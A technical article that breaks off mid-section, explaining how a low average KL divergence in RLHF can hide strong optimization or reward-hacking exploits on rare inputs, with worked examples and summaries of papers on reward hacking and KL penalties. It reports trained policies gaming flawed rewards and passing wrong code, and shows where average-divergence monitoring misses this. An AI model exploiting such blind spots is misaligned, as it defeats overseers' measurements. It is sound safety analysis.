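# How a low average divergence can hide strong optimization on rare inputs

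## Policy, reference and average divergence

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible response in a situation. A large language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could write to a prompt. The user sees one response sampled from that distribution. Developers usually train such a model in stages and want to know how much each stage changed it, so they compare the new model with the model from before the stage, called the reference policy. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, averaged over many prompts.

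People use the average divergence to judge how strongly a trained model has been optimized for its training score, as well as how far it has moved from the reference. They reason that if the average is small, the model still mostly does what the reference did, so it can't be very strongly optimized for the score. Whether that follows depends on what the average leaves out.

A scoring function (in training, the reward) assigns a number to each response to an input. The input distribution determines how often each input appears. Training prompts, benchmark questions and real users' messages have different distributions, so an average over one may differ from an average over another.

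### KL divergence for one input and for many

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same responses. Draw a response from the policy, divide the policy's probability of it by the reference's, take the natural logarithm, and average over the policy's draws. For a policy π, a reference π₀ and an input x:

D(x) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], summed over the responses y

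With natural logs, the unit is the nat. Suppose x allows only two responses, A and B. The reference gives each 50%, and the trained policy gives A 90% and B 10%. Then D(x) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If the policy always answered A, D(x) would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference also gave A a probability of only 1 in 1,000, D(x) would be ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. D(x) is large when the policy gives substantial probability to responses the reference almost never produces.

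(Swap the two distributions in the first case and 0.37 becomes 0.51. KL is therefore not a true distance, though practitioners call it one, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, points out.)

A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers sample. They generate a response from the policy, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens (word fragments) under each model, and subtract the reference's total from the policy's. The mean of this difference over many responses to one prompt estimates D(x). The mean of D(x) over a stated distribution of prompts is the average divergence, E[D(x)]. Because D(x) adds up contributions from every token, the same total may be spread along a response or concentrated in a few tokens.

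The "KL" in a training log may differ from this quantity. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, describe a trainer that uses a mean over tokens. Its sampling settings favour likelier tokens, but the probabilities come from the unadjusted model. The researchers treat the logged figure as a diagnostic, not an unbiased estimate. The units also matter, because a mean of 0.05 nats per token comes to roughly 50 nats per response when responses are a thousand tokens long.

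### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is where most people meet this number. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model always has some error. The main purpose of a KL penalty, according to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is to limit the damage from that error by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned. Training then maximizes

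average score − β · E[D(x)],

where β sets the price of moving away.

The post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* explains how the penalty changes the best possible policy. Without the penalty, that policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. With it, each response's probability is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. In the two-response example, suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. At β = 1, the best policy answers A 73% of the time, and its divergence from the reference is 0.11 nats. At β = 0.1, it answers A 99.995% of the time. A penalty can therefore weaken optimization of the score a lot or hardly at all, so its presence alone is little evidence that optimization is weak.

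In practice β can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set it to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reduced the reward by more than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty as of 2026, but reasoning training has moved away from it. In reasoning training, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model, and such a checker is harder to exploit. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as trained without the penalty. Lambert and coauthors tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but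 lowered the reward, and the final recipe sets β = 0.

Researchers still measure the divergence. One run in the same lecture, on the open model OLMo-2-7B, has β = 0 but logs the KL to the reference. The KL rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs over about a million episodes. A very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Maximizing, satisficing and percentile rank

Maximizing means choosing the highest-scoring response, while satisficing means accepting any response that scores well enough. A response's percentile rank is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same input that score no higher, and it measures where the response falls between ordinary and extreme.

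Suppose the reference gives ten responses to an input equally often, one for each score from 1 to 10. The response that scores 7 has a percentile rank of 70%. Three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Responses it gives | Mean percentile rank | D(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | all ten, equally often | 55% | 0 |
| Satisficer | those scoring 6 or more, equally often | 80% | 0.69 nats |
| Maximizer | only the one scoring 10 | 100% | 2.30 nats |

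The satisficer here picks at random among acceptable responses, which is how Kwa and colleagues suggest modelling one. A policy that always gave the response scoring 6 would also be a satisficer, but its divergence would be 2.30 nats, the same as the maximizer's. Divergence measures how much a policy's choices differ from the reference's, not whether they score better, so a high D(x) doesn't prove that a policy is maximizing.

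D(x) can also be low when the policy is maximizing perfectly. If the reference already gave the top response 99% of the time, a perfect maximizer would differ from it by only 0.01 nats. A low D(x) can therefore only rule out maximizing beyond what the reference already does.

### The inference from closeness

Low divergence is reassuring, at least on a single input, because a policy close to its reference mostly does what the reference does and so is not a strong maximizer. By definition, the reference produces an output in its own highest-scoring 1% about one time in a hundred. A policy that always did so would have a D(x) of at least ln 100, about 4.6 nats. A policy with a D(x) of 0.1 nats can do so at most about 8% of the time, whatever the scoring function or training method.

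Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, criticize a safety proposal that they call appealing and popular, which is to hold the agent near a familiar base policy. As they describe it, any very bad outcome that is unlikely under the base policy stays very unlikely, because the KL penalty is steep wherever the agent favours something the base policy almost never does.

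Other papers prove closely related theorems. *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, bounds how far a model's average score can move. If scores lie between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in expected score on each prompt x to √(2D(x)). Averaging over prompts then limits the overall change to the square root of twice the average divergence. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a bound of the same form for harm, in which average harm after fine-tuning is at most the reference's average harm, plus the same square-root term, plus the worst-case rate at which a guardrail model misses harmful text.

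The theorems are correct, but they give useful limits only when the divergence is very small. At an average of 0.02 nats, the *TMS* bound allows the average score to move by 0.2. At 2 nats it allows a move of 2, which is the whole range, so it rules nothing out. A KL in the tens of nats is far too large for the bounds to be useful. The theorems also limit only an average, so a permitted rise in harm could come from a slight shift on every prompt or from a complete change on a few.

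Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores of the reference's responses are light-tailed (roughly, extreme values are at least exponentially rare), the gain in average score shrinks to zero as the KL does. They also proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily small KL by making a few extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. The scores from two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which mildly supports the defenders.

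Lambert reports a loosely related result on forgetting from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026). They found that the loss of old skills after fine-tuning closely tracked the average KL between the original and the trained model (R² = 0.96). They measured that KL only on prompts from the *new* task, with the original model's distribution first in the formula. In these experiments, a single average from one set of inputs was a good guide to behaviour on others.

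### The square-root relation of 2022

Some early empirical support for the inference came from Anthropic in 2022, when Bai and colleagues plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The relationship was roughly linear for much of training, across models of several sizes.

Bai and colleagues explain the linear relation between score and the square root of KL by considering small changes to the policy. In the two-response example, where A scores 1 and B scores 0, moving the policy from 50% to 60% on A raises the average score by 0.1 and produces a divergence of 0.02 nats. Moving it to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 but quadruples the divergence to 0.08. Near the reference, the gain in score is approximately proportional to the change in the policy, and KL to the square of that change, so the gain grows with the square root of KL. Because this relation held for much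 of training, they inferred that most of RLHF stays in this region of small changes. They also noted a similarity to rejection sampling (drawing several responses from the original model and keeping the best), and asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on part of what it already did.

That was explicitly a conjecture. It also concerns two averages, the mean score and the mean KL divergence over responses sampled in training. We would expect a straight line between them if the policy had shifted gently on every prompt, but the line doesn't establish that it did.

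### Close on average and close on every input

The inference runs together two claims:

- Close on average: E[D(x)] is at most some small ε.
- Close on every input: D(x) is at most ε for each x.

The argument about the top 1% applies to each input separately, so it requires the policy to be close to the reference on every input. Developers penalize and log the average divergence, which can stay small even when D(x) is large on a few rare inputs, because each input counts only in proportion to its frequency.

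Inputs outside the measured distribution do not count towards the average divergence at all. Latif and colleagues point out that, in safety training, a bound on average KL limits average behaviour only on the measured prompts and in the measured context. Their experiments show how easily behaviour can differ outside that context. They trained models with a safety instruction in the prompt, including a comparison run with a KL penalty, and then tested them without the instruction, because users of an open model may never supply it.

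Closeness on every input is a much better premise, but it doesn't guarantee safety either. Cohen and colleagues define their KL with a maximum over everything the agent might observe, so averaging can't mask a large divergence on a rare observation. Their reference is an idealized Bayesian imitator of trusted people. In an unprecedented situation, such an imitator can't rule out simple behaviours that the people would never show, so it gives them some probability. A trained agent can then get near-maximal reward by making those behaviours more likely, and the KL this requires does not grow with how long the agent keeps acting. This weakness comes from the reference, which already allows the bad behaviour, so it would remain even if every D(x) were known exactly.

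Earlier in the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues separated the scores by type of prompt. Harmlessness scores on prompts written to provoke bad behaviour lay in the upper tail of the human comparison data, while helpfulness scores lay in the ordinary range. They concluded that training had over-optimized the policy for harmlessness and probably under-optimized it for helpfulness. Because they split the scores and not D(x), their results don't show how the divergence was distributed across inputs.

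## How a small average can hold a few extreme choices

Suppose a trained policy matches its reference exactly on most inputs and has a per-input divergence of d on the rest, which make up a share s of the total. The matching inputs contribute nothing, so the average divergence is

E[D(x)] = s × d.

An average of 0.1 nats could come from 0.1 nats on every input, from 1 nat on a tenth of them, or from 100 nats on one in a thousand.

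Let q be the reference's probability of giving a certain kind of response to an input, such as one that scores above a threshold. A policy that always gives that kind of response has a divergence of at least ln(1/q). The divergence is exactly ln(1/q) if the policy keeps the reference's proportions among the acceptable responses, because each of them then becomes 1/q times as likely. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a procedure that keeps redrawing until a response reaches the threshold. A divergence of d on an input therefore allows a policy to always give a kind of response that the reference gives with probability e^(−d).

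Say the reference gives a certain response with probability q. If the policy always gives that response on a share s of inputs and copies the reference elsewhere, the average divergence is s × ln(1/q). With an average of 0.1 nats and a share of 0.001, ln(1/q) is 100, so q can be as small as exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In practice, nobody would see such a response by sampling from the reference.

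This product is proportional to the share of inputs affected, but it grows only with the logarithm of rarity. If the policy affects half as many inputs, q can fall to its square, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million, without changing the average.

A large d doesn't prove that a choice was extreme, as with the policy that always gave the response scoring 6. If each token contributes about 1 nat of surprise, any particular 100-token reply has a reference probability of around exp(−100). A policy that always gave one such reply, even a dull one, would have a divergence of about 100 nats on that input. So q measures how extreme a choice is only if it is the total probability of all responses at least as extreme.

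A policy can also raise the average a lot by favoring one exact text that is very improbable under the reference. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that an open reward model would score highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model they used as a reference. A policy that produced this string at random 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats, and its mean reward would rise by only about 0.026. Producing the string on a fixed 1% of inputs instead would raise the KL by only about 0.05 nats. A limit of 0.1 nats on the average would rule out either policy. A small average leaves much more room for kinds of response that are rare under the reference than for one exact, extremely improbable text.

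### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A divergence in nats is hard to picture, so researchers often translate it into best-of-n sampling, which draws n samples from the reference and keeps the best one. A larger n means stronger selection.

The divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Line up the reference's responses from lowest score to highest on a scale from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. One draw from the reference then lands at a uniformly random point. The best of n draws lands at the highest of n random points, and the density of that highest point at position u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in a tie-free example from Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. The reference's density is 1 everywhere, so the log ratio at u is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Over best-of-n's own choices, ln u has a mean of −1/n. The divergence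 is therefore

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as roughly taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would have a divergence of ln n. The true divergence is almost 1 nat lower when n is large, because about 37% of the time none of the n draws falls in the top 1/n.

By this formula, best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats, best-of-10 has 1.40 and best-of-1,000 has 5.91. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to best-of-60,000, which has 10 nats. Going from best-of-1,000 to best-of-60,000 multiplies n by 60 but adds only about 4 nats.

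Best-of-n makes a good yardstick because it uses its divergence efficiently. In the examples that Beirami and colleagues worked through, it beat the reference's responses nearly as often as any policy with the same divergence could. Balasundaram and Rameshwar compared it with the policy that has the highest expected score for a given KL. They proved that the divergence between the two, per token, shrinks to zero as responses get longer, provided that each token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text and the reward is a sum over neighbouring tokens. (Real rewards seldom add up so neatly.)

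Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and Lambert reports the same of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. A trained policy with 5.91 nats on some input has therefore probably selected less strongly than best-of-1,000 would. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. As OpenAI's post puts it, "not all nats are equal", because a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, and a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

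### Why the formula is an upper bound

OpenAI's post presents the formula as exact for distributions without point masses, where no single response has a probability above zero. A language model's distribution consists entirely of point masses, because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. Several later papers still treated the formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower.

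Their first example has two possible outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1, each with a reference probability of one half. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. For best-of-2, the better output has a probability of 75%, and the divergence is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. For best-of-1,000, the policy practically always returns the better output. Its divergence is then about 0.69 nats (ln 2), the maximum for this example, while the formula gives 5.91 and keeps growing with n.

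The discrepancy comes from duplicates. Once the better output has turned up, further draws can't improve on it. Each output occupies a whole stretch of the line-up from 0 to 1, and the formula counts how much best-of-n favours the upper end of each stretch over the lower end. Both ends are the same output, so this doesn't affect what the policy writes. Merging points that stand for the same output can lower the KL but never raise it, so the formula can overstate the KL but never understate it. Mroueh (2024) proves the same bound differently in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

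The formula's error depends on the input. If no response has a reference probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-1,000, that error stays below 0.01 nats when δ is 5 × 10⁻⁹ or less. Most long, open-ended replies are at least that improbable, but short factual answers aren't. When the researchers gave Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at around n = 20.

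Ties in score between different responses have the same effect. Suppose a program marks answers only as right or wrong, and the reference is right half the time. If best-of-1,000 chooses at random among the right answers, its divergence is again at most 0.69 nats. The selection only avoids wrong answers, even though there may be thousands of different right ones.

The formula's bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over any distribution of prompts. A policy that applies best-of-n to only some prompts can therefore have a lower average divergence than the formula predicts. Where ties are common, though, its choices are also less extreme than n suggests.

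### The 1% example

Suppose there are 10,000 equally frequent inputs, all open-ended enough that ties are negligible. The policy behaves like best-of-1,000 on 100 of them and is identical to the reference on the other 9,900. We will call this the 1% example.

Each affected input has a divergence of 5.91 nats, but the average over all 10,000 inputs is 0.059 nats. In the two-response case where the reference gives A and B 50% each, a policy that gives A 67% of the time also has a divergence of 0.059 nats. Someone who saw only the average could reasonably picture a mild shift like this on every input.

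Very different policies have the same average:

| Policy on the affected inputs | D(x) on those inputs | Affected inputs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.00 nats | 59 |
| Best-of-1,000 (the 1% example) | 5.91 nats | 100 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 nats | 421 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 nats | 3,059 |

Using best-of-2 on about 31% of inputs applies only a slight preference for better responses. With best-of-1,000 on 1% of inputs, the response chosen on those inputs is typically in about the top 0.1% of what the reference would write. An observer can't tell these two policies apart from their average divergence alone.

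If only 0.5% of inputs were affected, the same average would allow selection as strong as best-of-370,000. At 0.1%, it would allow roughly best-of-10²⁶. Nobody could draw that many responses, so such a policy could only come from training that changed the model's probabilities directly.

The 1% example also assumes zero divergence on all other inputs, which makes the affected inputs easier to detect from the average. In a real training run, the other inputs would have some divergence too. If it were 2 nats on each of them, the average would be 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 5.91, or 2.04 nats, compared with 2.00 in a run with no specially affected inputs. Anyone reading a training log would probably take the difference for noise.

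A limit on each input separately would exclude the example. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the standard training problem this way, requiring D(x) to be at most some ε for every prompt. Any ε below 5.91 nats would forbid best-of-1,000 on any of the 10,000 inputs. But Beirami and colleagues add in a footnote that, in practice, one can only solve the problem by averaging over a set of prompts.

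### What the average guarantees

The average does limit how common large divergences can be. Since D(x) is never negative, inputs can't offset one another. If a share s of inputs has a divergence of d or more, those inputs alone add at least s × d to the average. Dividing by d gives Markov's inequality:

share of inputs with D(x) ≥ d is at most E[D(x)] / d.

In the 1% example, the average of 0.059 nats means that at most 5.9% of inputs can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, and at most 1% can have 5.91 nats or more. Exactly 1% of inputs in the example reach 5.91 nats, so the average alone cannot give a tighter bound at that level.

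The inequality is informative only when d is well above the average. For any d below 0.059 nats, the upper limit on the share is over 100%, so it rules nothing out. When the average is large, this happens at much larger values of d too. According to the 2022 post, reinforcement learning in OpenAI's summarization work typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. With an average of 10 nats, every input could have more divergence than best-of-1,000, or a tenth of them could have 100 nats each.

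Even a very small average is a weak guarantee about very rare inputs. To ensure that fewer than one input in a million has a divergence of 5.91 nats or more, the average would have to be below 0.000006 nats. And for any particular input there is hardly a guarantee at all: with an average of 0.059 nats over 10,000 inputs, one of them could have 591 nats if the rest had none. (How likely a random test is to include an affected input is a separate calculation.)

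A second guarantee concerns behaviour instead of inputs. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) treats the average divergence as a single KL between two distributions over prompt–response pairs, with the same prompts in both. A KL between two distributions can't increase if one records less about each draw. So suppose we record only whether a response shows some behaviour, which the reference shows at an overall rate of q and the policy at an overall rate of p. Then

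p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ E[D(x)].

Suppose the reference shows the behaviour once in a million responses. With an average divergence of 0.059 nats, the policy can show it in at most about 0.75% of responses, or one in 134, which is still several thousand times the reference's rate. The policy reaches this limit by spreading the behaviour evenly over all inputs. If the reference's rate is one in a million on every input, the same average also allows the policy to show the behaviour every time on about 0.43% of inputs and match the reference on the rest. Making the behaviour certain on a few inputs therefore doesn't reduce the KL needed for a given overall rate.

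Cohen and colleagues point out a third guarantee, which is absolute. An outcome that is impossible under the reference is also impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference. If the average divergence across inputs is finite, this holds for every input that has a positive frequency. The guarantee seldom rules out much for language models, because they normally give every possible token at least a tiny probability.

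### Limits on frequency and limits on harm

These guarantees all concern how often something happens, but harm also depends on how bad it is when it happens. If the policy does h more harm than the reference on a fraction s of inputs, and the two are identical elsewhere, the average increase in harm is s × h. The average divergence limits s, given the size of the divergence on those inputs, but contains no information about h.

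A limit on s is enough for some applications. If the worst possible result is a clumsy paragraph, a policy that behaves oddly 1% of the time is only a nuisance. But a service that handles a million conversations a day would have 10,000 affected ones, and if the policy can move money or delete files, even one of them may do unacceptable harm.

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues illustrates how much behavior can change on one input under a modest KL limit. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They set a hard limit on the KL for the whole conversation instead of using the usual penalty. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned mostly to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the sentiment model gave empty replies a neutral reward of 0.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used to compare pairs of transcripts,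 rated the original model's teacher better 89% of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, it still rated the original better 85% of the time. A policy that behaved like the 20-nat teacher in 1% of conversations and matched the original model in the rest would have an average KL of at most 0.2 nats.

Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They attribute this mismatch to the weakness described earlier, that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviours people would never show. A response can therefore be stranger by human standards than its D(x) indicates.

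When scores have no upper limit, rarer and more extreme choices can raise the average score just as much while adding almost nothing to the average divergence. The earlier result from Kwa and colleagues, that heavy-tailed scores allow any average score at arbitrarily small KL, rests on the same arithmetic as the 1% example. Suppose the reference's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises that probability to 1/t. With t = 1,000, one in a thousand of the policy's responses scores above t, the mean score rises by about 1.5, and the KL is about 0.013 nats. With t = 1,000,000, one response in a million scores above t, and the mean score still rises by about 1.5, but the KL is under 0.00003 nats.

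Zhang and colleagues give a similar example. A selector chooses among n values drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. It picks the largest with probability proportional to 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded, but the expected value of the choice grows without limit.

Bounded or light-tailed scores prevent this runaway growth, but they don't limit harm in the same way, because an action with a reward between 0 and 1 can still cause damage that has no fixed upper limit.

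*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about the same result, notes that these policies are hard to recognize from their output, since nearly everything they do is what the reference would have done. One remedy it suggests is to cap the ratio of any action's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. A cap of 10 would rule out using best-of-1,000 on any input in the 1% example, because best-of-1,000 makes the very best responses nearly 1,000 times likelier. If no response to any input can become more than ten times as likely, and harm is never negative, then average harm can also be at most ten times the reference's, however unevenly the policy spreads its changes.

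## Why training may concentrate pressure on some inputs

The 1% example shows only what a small average divergence permits. The standard objective (average score minus β times average divergence) also permits very uneven policies, and on some inputs an extreme policy maximizes it. It is harder to say whether real training produces such policies.

### The best policy for each input

Both terms of the objective are averages over inputs, so it splits into a separate problem for each input x: maximize the mean score on x minus β·D(x). Each nat of divergence on x subtracts β from that input's objective, however much the policy diverges on other inputs. The best policy therefore moves away from the reference on x for as long as each additional nat raises the mean score there by more than β.

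The solution for each input is the reweighting of the reference described earlier, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, write as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the score, and the rescaling factor Z(x) is the mean of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses to x. This reweighting is known as exponential tilting. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rearranges the objective on x, for any policy π, into

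mean score − β·D(x) = β·ln Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π*. The same identity gives the cost of missing the optimum. As *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) points out, a policy falls short on each input by β times its divergence from π*. (None of this is new. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.)

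To see how much divergence the optimum has on one input, let t = 1/β, and let A(t) be ln Z(x) as a function of t. The optimum's mean score is the derivative A′(t), so D(x) = t·A′(t) − A(t). If the scores differ by much less than β, then A(t) is close to t·m + t²·V/2, where m and V are the mean and variance of the reference's scores on x. Substituting gives

D(x) ≈ V / (2β²).

When the scores on an input have a standard deviation of 0.1β, the divergence on that input is 0.005 nats. At a standard deviation of 0.5β, it is 0.125 nats, 25 times as much. Using the same β for every input therefore puts most of the divergence on the inputs where the reference's scores vary most.

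GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is common in reasoning training, generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's mean. Many versions then divide the result by the group's standard deviation. This evens out differences between prompts, but it also gives a lone success much more weight. If half the responses in a group pass a test, each pass counts as 1, whereas a single pass among 64 responses counts as about 7.9.

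### An exploit on one input in a thousand

The variance formula is inaccurate when a rare response scores far above the rest. Suppose that on 0.1% of inputs there is an exploit, a way of getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring. On these inputs, the reference produces the exploit once in 10,000 responses, and it scores 15β more than any other response. Tilting multiplies its odds by e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, which raises them from 1 in 10,000 to about 327 to 1. The optimal policy then uses the exploit 99.7% of the time on these inputs, where its divergence from the reference is about 9.2 nats.

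If every other input has 0.005 nats, the average divergence is

0.999 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 9.2 ≈ 0.014 nats.

The rare inputs contribute about 65% of the average divergence. In the two-response example, a policy that gave A 58% of the time instead of 50% would have the same average.

These inputs would be hard to identify in advance. Under the reference, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.15β, not much more than the 0.1β that gives an ordinary input its 0.005 nats. The variance formula predicts 0.011 nats for them, but the actual divergence is about 800 times larger. Drawing more samples from the reference only partly helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates tilted policies by drawing 8,192 reference responses per prompt and reweighting them. If an exploit had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would miss it 44% of the time, and the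 calculated optimum would then show no sign of it.

Exploiting the rare inputs adds 0.0058β to the objective's average value, while tilting all the ordinary inputs adds 0.005β. An optimizer using the exact objective would therefore miss more than half of the available gain if it ignored the rare inputs, even though they are only one in a thousand.

The rewards used in training have flaws that a model can exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cause in RLHF. The reward model learns from limited data, so on a given prompt it may overrate a response that people dislike. In programming tasks, the flaw is often a test suite that accepts wrong code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found a wrong but passing patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software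 issues, and a stronger attacker raised the figure to 57.8%. On 61 scientific tasks run from a terminal, an automated attacker found no exploits. Exploits are thus common in some environments and scarce in others, which is roughly the condition for training to put uneven pressure on different inputs.

The same arithmetic applies when a rare response is actually better. Xu and colleagues trained a summarization policy without a KL penalty, using a deliberately pessimistic reward model. The final policy had a high KL divergence from the data but still performed well.

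### When an exploit pays

Let q be the exploit's probability under the reference, and let a be its score advantage divided by β. The optimal policy uses it with probability

q·eᵃ / (1 − q + q·eᵃ),

which reaches one half when a = ln((1 − q)/q), or very nearly ln(1/q). Below that threshold the optimal policy mostly leaves the exploit alone, and above it the exploit takes over within a few multiples of β. For q = 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 9.2.

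| Score advantage | Use of the exploit | D(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 1.5% | 0.06 nats |
| 9.2β | 50% | 3.9 nats |
| 12β | 94% | 8.5 nats |
| 15β | 99.7% | 9.2 nats |

Rarity gives little protection, because an exploit 100 times rarer needs an advantage only 4.6β larger. A reference that gave the exploit zero probability would protect fully. Cohen and colleagues favour such a reference, a "pessimistic" imitator that gives no probability to anything the trusted people might never do. However, it may rule out so much that no policy can stay close to it.

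Bounding the scores gives only limited protection. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no advantage can exceed 1, and an exploit with q = 1 in 10,000 crosses the threshold only if β is below about 0.11. But developers often set β lower than that. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports RLHF runs with β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the same exploit would appear 69% of the time on the affected inputs if its advantage were 1. At β = 0.01, an exploit with that advantage would reach the threshold even if its reference probability were e⁻¹⁰⁰. Many recent reasoning recipes set β to 0, which removes the threshold.

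Clipping the penalty can make the problem worse. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) explains that practitioners often cap the log ratio of each sampled response because a few extreme values can destabilize training. It shows that the cap reduces noise but leaves an error in the objective that more data doesn't remove. Suppose the cap is 5 and an exploit with q = 1 in 10,000 has an advantage of 6β. Without the cap, the optimal policy uses the exploit about 4% of the time. With the cap, always using it gains 6β and incurs a penalty of only 5β, so this scores higher than staying with the reference. No published experiment seems to have tested whether clipping makes rare exploits more common.

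Pass-or-fail scoring limits concentration in a different way. A passing exploit gets the same score as a passing honest solution, so tilting multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the optimum as a filter that shifts probability from failing to passing responses but keeps the reference's mix of passing responses. If the reference solves a task honestly half the time and exploits it once in 10,000 tries, the optimal policy exploits it at most 0.02% of the time, however small β is. If the reference exploits the task just as often but solves it honestly only once in a million tries, the optimal policy exploits it 99% of the time when β is close to zero. We would therefore expect pass-or-fail scoring to concentrate pressure on tasks that the reference almost never solves honestly.

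### Exploits that training never samples

Actual training samples responses and adjusts the model's parameters rather than computing the optimum, so it can't directly reinforce an exploit that it never samples. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a run with a million responses would include about 1,000 responses to the affected inputs. The expected number of exploits among them is 0.1, so there is a 90% chance that the run samples no exploits.

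An exploit also tends to become rarer while it goes unsampled. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why this happens in GRPO. When GRPO samples K responses per prompt, a response with probability much lower than 1/K usually contributes nothing to the update, and it loses probability as the sampled successes gain it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found the same pattern in a trained model, where GRPO often raised the probability of correct solutions that were already likely but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones.

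Evidence from individual tokens supports the same conclusion, but it doesn't show how likely whole responses were before training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where reasoning training had changed the next-token distribution most. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the trained model's most likely token had a probability below 1% before training in only about 5% of these positions. A whole response can still be rare when none of its tokens is, because ten successive tokens with a probability of 40% each have a combined probability of about 1 in 10,000.

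*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model must sample a rare action for RL to reinforce it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers edited the training games to control how often the models saw a player switch tools at that point. They then applied GRPO without a KL penalty.

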